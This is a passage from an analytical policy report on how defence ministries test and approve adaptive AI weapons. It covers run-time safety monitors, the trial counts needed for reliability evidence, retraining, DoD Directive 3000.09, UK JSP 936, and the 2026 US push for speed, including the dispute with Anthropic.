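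Using such a system in war would require a much broader safety case. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examined a proposed test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. It describes the test's safety analysis as only a subset of what an operational system would need. The testers would plan every scenario beforehand and keep a human pilot ready to take over. An uncrewed aircraft in combat would have no pilot aboard, and its operators could not plan for everything an enemy might do.

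### What happens near a limit

Disconnecting the main controller is acceptable in a test but could lose a fight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler monitor called Guardrails, which they tried on the X-62A in September 2024. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

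Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup turn now, and β sets how sharply Guardrails intervenes. If engineers measure the margin in seconds and set β to 0.5, λ is below 0.01 at ten seconds, so the pilot notices almost nothing. At two seconds λ is 0.37, and at zero the backup has full control.

A human flew the aircraft in these tests and tried to break the limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, which covered altitude, g-force and a virtual fence. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a similar monitor to supervise a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

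The aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The model behind Guardrails simplified how the controls respond, treated the aircraft as a single point, and ignored the wind. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid if the real system differs significantly from its model. Battle damage could easily create such a difference, so a backup turn that works for an intact aircraft may not work for one with a hole in its wing.

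The aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed against the altitude limits. Stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. Guardrails also intervened fairly far above the altitude floor, which took away some usable airspace. So even a limit that nobody may cross involves a tradeoff, because intervening earlier leaves more room for errors in the model but less room to manoeuvre.

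### Why a monitor cannot check who is a civilian

A monitor can detect that an aircraft is flying too low even when the AI is making a mistake, because the altimeter's reading doesn't depend on the AI. But no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian, which depends on who they are and what they are doing. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard sheep may look just like a fighter without a uniform. The backup action is often simply to hold fire, but engineers lack a reliable way to tell when the weapon should do so.

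*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) sets two conditions for a safety monitor. Engineers must be able to implement its specification correctly, and they need stronger assurance for the monitor than for the complex function it checks. A monitor that enforces "stay above 500 metres" can meet both conditions, but one that enforces "do not fire at civilians" meets neither, because it would need its own recogniser for civilians, which would be about as hard to verify as the one it checks.

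A second recogniser can still reduce errors, depending on how many mistakes the two have in common. Suppose each mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters, and the weapon fires only if both identify a fighter. If their errors are independent, the weapon makes the mistake with 0.25% of civilians:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

If the second recogniser repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, the figure is 4%, only slightly better than using one recogniser. Recognisers trained on similar images are likely to share many errors. The attack that beat KataGo in the Go experiments also worked against other programs, which is another reason for caution.

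A monitor can instead enforce rules based on measurable proxies for civilian status, such as location and time. It can block every strike within 200 metres of a mapped hospital, or on a market road during trading hours. These rules can prevent many deaths without requiring the system to identify anyone, but they do not protect a family sheltering in a barn that no map marks as a home. To avoid striking that family, the force has to rely on the recogniser, and only testing can establish its error rate.

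### How many trials are enough?

Suppose each trial either succeeds or fails, the trials are independent, and the system fails with probability p. It will pass n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

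Testers need 299 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately the number of trials needed.

A single failure makes the test much longer, because the sum now has to include every way of failing exactly once:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

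| Failures during the test | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

Testers have to choose the length of the test in advance. If they plan 2,995 trials and extend the test to 4,740 after seeing a failure, they give the system a second chance to pass. A system that fails in exactly 0.1% of trials would pass the test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

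Requiring a perfect score would also reject many systems that are safe enough. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. To reject fewer of these systems, a ministry could pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

By this measure, the X-62A's record is short. Even if all 27 intercepts attempted in April 2026 succeeded, they would rule out only failure rates above about 10.5%. The 14 Guardrails test points rule out only rates above about 19%. Confidence in Guardrails comes mostly from the mathematics of how it works, and the flights serve as a check on the model.

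Civil aviation also cannot rely on testing alone. Hobbs and colleagues cite its standard for "extremely improbable" failures, one per billion flight hours. Showing that rate by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying. Engineers can analyse a simple backup controller instead, but Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

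Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but these only measure how often the system fails in the simulator. An official from one of the X-62A programmes called live flights "critical" for checking how much the simulator differs from real flight.

### Testing a model that changes every week

If engineers retrain a recogniser every week and test each version from scratch against the 0.1% limit, they need 2,995 trials a week, or 155,740 a year. A force that could run only 50 live trials a week would need about 60 weeks to test one version.

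Even full weekly tests would let some bad versions through. Suppose all 52 versions in a year had a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, just too high to accept. Each would have a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passed would be about 93%.

Evidence from earlier versions can reduce the work. One approach is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded images. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so:

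new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of images on which they disagree

If the old version fails on at most 0.05% of images and the versions disagree on 0.03%, the new version fails on at most 0.08%. Testers can count disagreements without labelling the images, so they can use a very large collection. But a useful update often changes far more than 0.03% of answers. The drone recogniser that went from finding 88 of every 100 armoured vehicles to 95 must have disagreed with its predecessor on at least 7 of every 100. Testers would have to check those disagreements by hand to see which version was right. The method also assumes that the recordings resemble future missions. It works less well for models that steer, because a drone that turns left will collect different images from one that turns right.

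Testers can also count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose evidence loses 10% of its value with each retraining, and every version so far has passed all its trials. The evidence from m trials a week then builds up to:

m + 0.9m + 0.81m + … = 10m

About 300 new trials a week would therefore be enough to maintain the equivalent of 2,995. This assumes that each version is probably about as good as the last. A batch of mislabelled ambulances would make that assumption false. If the failure rate jumped to 0.3%, three times the limit, the new version would still pass 300 trials about 41% of the time, but it would almost certainly fail a full test. No formula can establish that 10% was the right discount, so testers need to apply a bigger one after a major change to the data or the training method.

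Run-time assurance also reduces the testing burden, because its fixed limits remain valid after retraining. The weekly test can therefore focus on what the monitor cannot measure, such as whether the recogniser still distinguishes ambulances from tanks.

For a model that learns in use, testers would have to treat a whole mission, including everything the model learns, as one trial. To show that fewer than 0.1% of missions end in unapproved harm, they would need 2,995 missions without such harm, and the range of experiences in those missions would have to match what the model might learn from in war.

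### What the trials cover

A measured failure rate applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If testers spread 2,995 trials evenly over five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, each of the 20 combinations gets about 150. If the system never fails, the test shows a failure rate below 0.1% for that even mix, but only below about 2% for any single combination, such as snow in a forest. Showing 0.1% separately for every combination would take 59,900 trials.

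The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames from one flight over one valley may count as little more than one trial, since the vehicles, light and background hardly change.

Attackers found ways to beat the Go program KataGo, so testers also need a separate exercise in which skilled attackers try to defeat the military system. Testers can't use the results to estimate how often the system will fail in a future war, because nobody knows how hard the enemy will try to defeat it.

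Boardman and McNeish offer technical guidance that goes beyond counting trials. Their paper summarises research funded by the UK Ministry of Defence and is not ministry policy. They recommend testing and certifying individual systems and groups of connected systems. A force that connects one system to others should reassess it and watch for behaviour that appears only in combination. For example, a recogniser and a route planner may each pass their own tests but fail together because the planner keeps choosing routes that point the recogniser into low sun.

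They also want everyone who deploys or uses an AI system to learn its capabilities and limitations. In the NATO research they draw on, one of the six dimensions of human control is how well users can predict what a system will do in different circumstances. Crews therefore need to know the conditions in which the system was tested, as well as how often it failed.

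## How do defence ministries settle the conflict in practice?

Defence ministries mostly settle the conflict by writing a strict standard and letting named officials decide how much predictability is enough to meet it. The most detailed public example is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs autonomous weapons from design to use. The department first issued the directive in 2012. In June, the White House ordered an update by 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the 2023 text is the last confirmed version.

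### The standard in Directive 3000.09

Under the directive, testing, training and doctrine must together provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Testers must assume that the enemy will take realistic countermeasures, so a recognition system that works only on last year's camouflage would not meet this standard. The standard comes much closer to requiring predictability than the department's 2020 principles do. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 uses nearly the same words as the directive.

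The department did not specify who must be able to anticipate a system's behaviour, but it told the armed services to train commanders and operators to understand the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. A weapon whose behaviour only its developers could predict would have trouble meeting the directive as a whole.

The weapon must also finish each engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to break off or get more input from an operator before it continues. A clock or a run-time monitor can enforce these limits.

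The standard is less strict than it looks. Designers have to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that "minimize" does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never engaging a target. Its definition of failure includes decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so an unintended engagement still counts as a failure when an enemy's surprise caused it. But a weapon can still pass if such engagements are rare enough, given what it achieves. Officials weigh harm against success when they choose the acceptable level, and the weapon then has to meet it.

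The directive doesn't give a figure for that level. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and the director of operational test and evaluation oversees the standards for realistic tests. The amount of evidence required depends on the possible consequences of a mistake, so a munition that could kill many people needs more evidence than a device that jams radios.

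The directive covers only weapons and excludes cyber tools, mines and unarmed platforms, among other things. The drone that gets a new recogniser every Monday and reports armoured vehicles to the artillery is unarmed, so the directive appears not to cover it, even though the artillery may fire on an ambulance that the drone mislabels. The directive clearly covers the loitering munition that attacks military trucks without further human approval.

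### Retraining the munition

The directive requires one kind of adaptation. Tests of a weapon that uses AI must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its autonomy algorithms on new data. Before fielding, senior officials must also verify that engineers can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. If retraining the munition to recognise a new decoy took a year, it could fail these checks for being too rigid. The department is using retraining between missions to restore the predictability that a weapon loses as the enemy adapts.

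After the first operational test, every further change needs "appropriate" checks, using automated tools wherever feasible, to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers also look for new or revised "operating states". The munition might have four: searching, confirming a target, attacking and returning to base. If an update adds a fifth, such as landing on a roof to wait, the director of operational test and evaluation can order tests of how the munition behaves in that state. If an update instead lets the munition go straight from searching to attacking, it changes what the directive calls the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states. The whole weapon may then need another operational test.

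These triggers suit conventional software better than trained models. Retraining a recogniser leaves the four states and the routes between them in place, but it changes which vehicles cause the munition to switch from confirming to attacking. Such a change can kill the passengers of a minibus. The general rule about critical safety features should still cover this change if the engineers count the ability to tell a minibus from a military truck as one of those features, but the directive does not define the term.

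The service that owns the weapon must also monitor the weapon's operating environment, because a change there may call for new tests. A frozen munition may therefore need retesting if the enemy buys different trucks. This addresses much of the worry that test results go out of date, provided someone notices the change.

No separate rule covers a model that learns in use. On a strict reading, the rule on further changes would require testing each new set of parameters, which nobody could do during a mission. A programme office might answer that the learning procedure is part of the system that officials approved. The office would then have to show that the munition functions "as anticipated" in every version that learning might produce.

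### Three officials, twice

Most autonomous weapons that can kill also need approval from three senior officials at two points. For the munition, the process would run like this:

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They verify, among other things, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, that the test plans cover possible enemy actions, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
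2. Engineers build the munition and testers try it out.
3. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The three officials now look at results, including performance in realistic conditions, the training of operators and the final legal review. They also check that somebody will monitor changes in the environment, the data and the way forces use the weapon.
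4. Commanders may then use the munition only in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

All three have to approve, so any one of them can stop the weapon.

A modified munition needs both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or likely countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. The number of repeat reviews therefore depends largely on how broadly they worded the first approval. If they approved only one version of the recogniser, weekly retraining could require 104 reviews a year, two for each new version. They might need no further reviews until the army wanted to use the munition in towns if they had instead approved a retraining procedure with fixed tests for every version.

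Only the second approach is practical for weekly updates, but it moves the decision about each version from three of the department's most senior people to whoever runs the tests.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review but still need tests and a legal review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The second and third are supervised weapons that select only equipment as targets and defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The fourth is weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

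Whether a munition counts as semi-autonomous depends on what its operator can select. The department accepts a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank. A munition built only to attack one convoy that an officer has selected would not need the review. The same airframe would need it if built to attack any military truck it finds, even if it could also attack a selected convoy.

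Defensive weapons covered by the exemption can still be unpredictable. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were doing broadly the kind of job the exemption now covers. There is also strong pressure to approve defensive weapons quickly. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons would probably qualify for the exemption if an operator supervised them.

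In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who conduct it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The waiver doesn't cover the separate rules on testing and legal review, so the munition is still required to function as anticipated, but the three officials who would normally check this no longer do so.

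A legislative provision collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI laws, would at least require the secretary to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, with the reason, the expected duration and a description of the weapon.

### Has any weapon been through the review?

Outsiders do not know how strictly the department applies its standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When civil society groups asked in January 2023, a defence official replied that he could not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was still silent that October. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)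 called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive.

The weapons may all have fitted an exemption, or some may have received waivers or passed review in secret. In each case, the public has no example of reviewers applying "sufficient confidence" to a real weapon, so it cannot tell whether they would accept one wrong strike in a hundred or insist on no more than one in ten thousand.

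Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023). He also said the revision was not a major policy change. On his account, whether a weapon is approved depends on how officials apply the requirements, a process that outsiders cannot see.

### The UK's JSP 936

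The British rules cover far more systems. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it covers both the unarmed drone that looks for armoured vehicles and software that orders spare parts. In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice.

The cover note weakens the "must". Many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024, so the ministry called JSP 936 in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state". Under the note, a team that cannot yet fully meet the requirements should understand the risk and plan how to comply. If reliability were a strict requirement, a drone team that could not demonstrate it would have to keep the drone on the ground, but the cover note apparently lets the team carry on while it works towards the standard.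 The ministry said that applying everything at once might "inadvertently handicap" research and the development of new capabilities.

The ministry relies heavily on named people. JSP 936 adds Responsible AI Senior Officers to the duty holders in the ministry's 2022 principles. Each defence organisation nominates its own, and they help decide how it will carry out the rules. Other nominated staff must ensure that the people who work with a system have the right qualifications and experience for that kind of AI. Ethical risk assessments are among the tasks that organisations should consider doing first, and the ministry has given them a template for a "model card", a short description of what a model is for and how well it performs.

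The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It believes that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and that almost any concept could probably meet the rules if a team designs it well. It expects teams to change the system, or the arrangements around it, until people have meaningful control, and accepts that this may restrict how the system operates. Suppose the drone's recogniser mistakes 5 of every 100 ambulances for armoured vehicles. The team would probably keep the drone away from hospitals, or have a person check each position before the artillery receives it, and would cancel the drone only as a last resort.

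Like the 2022 principles, JSP 936 treats modification as a normal part of an AI system's life. It also refers teams to the ministry's policy on configuration management, the practice of recording exactly which version of a system is in use. With a new version each week, a crew that reports a strange error needs these records to know which recogniser made it. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 itself at least every two years, a period in which the drone would receive about a hundred new recognisers. That commitment made a review due by about November 2026.

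### Who applies NATO's principles?

NATO leaves much of the work of approval to its members, but helps them with test centres and assessment templates. A British team would apply the NATO principles largely by following JSP 936, which argues in its cover note that responsible AI processes increase assurance between allies. An American team working on a weapon would follow Directive 3000.09.

These procedures differ. If an American drone sends target positions to a British battery, British officers cannot assume that the drone's recognition software has been through the checks they would expect of their own. The 2020 principles would still apply to the drone, but the more detailed American tests probably would not, because it is unarmed. A common list of principles does not remove this difference, so allies who want to rely on each other's systems would have to compare test records.

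### Why the United States moved towards speed

Ukraine is the usual example of why slow approval is dangerous. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, call it a "now-familiar point" that battlefield technology there outpaces armed forces. The cost of delay is easy to calculate with invented figures. Suppose a new recogniser finds 92% of enemy trucks, but loses 4 percentage points a week as the enemy changes its camouflage, and engineers finish a new version every week. If approval takes one week, the version in the field is on average a week and a half old. If approval takes four weeks, it is four and a half weeks old:

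one week: 92 − 4 × 1.5 = 86%; four weeks: 92 − 4 × 4.5 = 74%

During the three extra weeks of testing, 12 more trucks in every 100 go unidentified. The delay may still be worthwhile if the longer tests catch a batch of mislabelled ambulances, but a ministry that counts only the errors its tests prevent will overlook those trucks. The older version may also be making more mistakes about civilian vehicles by then.

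American policy gave this drawback much more weight in 2026. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth pledged to build an "AI-first" force. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* describes Swarm Forge, one of the strategy's projects, as a competition to discover, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI. The strategy also created a waiver board that could in principle waive the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is not a statute. The directive's own waiver clause does not cover those rules.

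In June the White House ordered an annual review of the directive as well as the immediate update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports this first fixed review cycle in the directive's history, but argues that a revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption.

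That describes the emphasis fairly, but the White House also asked for standard methods of testing and verifying national security AI, due within 120 days, and for plans that include an AI test range. Faster testing would reduce the conflict between speed and predictability if it stayed as thorough, but cutting tests short would only hide the conflict.

In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, in the hope that the ally would expel American forces, which depend on allies for bases and overflight. The enemy would then gain from the weapon's unpredictability even if the weapon performed well in battle. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this risk and which staff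 were working on preventing civilian harm.

Horowitz was less worried, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the current directive could adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders do have a strong reason to want reliable weapons, since unreliable ones can hit their own side, but the Patriot case showed that an armed force can still leave a known fault in a weapon it uses.

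Congress could protect some of the tests from these changes, because the January board could not waive a rule set by statute. The Senate bill would write parts of the directive's testing procedure into law, according to NOTUS, and would require the department to report incidents and share details of its safety tests.

The department is also creating Autonomous Warfare Command, which the 2023 directive did not foresee. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, and it is meant to bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and that its approved mission includes a promise to "operationalize adaptation". It may get powers to buy equipment as the armed services do. The directive makes the services, the defence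 agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing weapons, monitoring them and submitting them for review. Unless an update adds the new command to that list, it could buy adaptive weapons that another organisation is responsible for testing.

The number of changes will probably grow as well. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the new procedures took effect on 8 September. If AI lets programmers update weapons faster, testers will have more versions to check.

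### The dispute with Anthropic

The department also disagreed with a supplier over who may rule out a use of AI. In January, it adopted a policy that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic, an American AI company, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The department responded in February and March with what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

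In the June memorandum, the White House argues that troops need "full confidence" that their AI tools will be available when they matter most. It therefore told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that troops depend on. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but it extends much of the department's position to all national security agencies.

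Anthropic's safeguards were stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows an autonomous weapon to enter service if it passes its tests and reviews. The safeguards excluded fully autonomous weapons regardless of test results. The advantage of such a ban is that nobody has to estimate how often a general-purpose model would pick the wrong target. The disadvantage for the department is that a private company would set a limit that no official could waive, even to stop missiles aimed at a city.

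The two sides may have meant different weapons by "fully autonomous". The directive's glossary defines "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" weapons, but not "fully autonomous" ones. A ship's gun that picks its own targets counts as autonomous under the directive even if a sailor can override it, but many people would not call that gun fully autonomous. Just Security treats this lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. A contract that used the term without defining it could leave the company and the department with different ideas of what they had signed.

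### Who sets the threshold?

American and British procedures combine five devices, which place the decision in different hands.

| Device | Example | Requirement or tradeoff? | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifiers | "Appropriate" checks; "sufficient confidence" | A requirement whose level officials can adjust | Whoever applies the rule |
| A named official who accepts the risk | The British duty holder | A tradeoff, unless policy sets a minimum | That official |
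| Narrower conditions of use | The munition may attack only in open country | A requirement inside the limits, bought with missions given up outside them | The authority that approves the weapon |
| A new review after a change | The army wants to use the munition in towns | A requirement to renew the evidence | The officials who defined the first approval |
| Waivers | The deputy secretary skips the senior review in an emergency | A tradeoff against urgency | The deputy secretary |

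Narrower conditions of use are often the best bargain. The munition in the earlier example was wrong in 1% of engagements in open country and 21% in towns. In 100 engagements, of which 10 are in towns, it would make about 3 wrong strikes. An approval limited to open country would prevent 2.1 of them and give up 7.9 correct strikes:

wrong strikes prevented: 10 × 0.21 = 2.1; correct strikes given up: 10 × 0.79 = 7.9

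The army keeps about 92% of its correct strikes and avoids 70% of the wrong ones. It gives up about 3.8 correct strikes for each wrong one it prevents, and an approving officer can show that ratio to a commander who wants the towns included. The calculation is possible only because the testers recorded results separately for each setting.

A named official can make a similar calculation for a single mission, but needs the same figures and some independence from the people who want the weapon. The American reviewers share a veto, which makes it harder for one impatient official to get a weapon approved. A duty holder who decides alone can act faster and is easier to hold responsible afterwards.

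Waivers are easier to trace than qualifiers, even though they look like the greatest threat to predictability. Somebody has to request a waiver, somebody has to grant it, and Congress can ask to see it. An official who decides that thin evidence gives "sufficient confidence" does not need a waiver, and may leave no sign that the standard has dropped.
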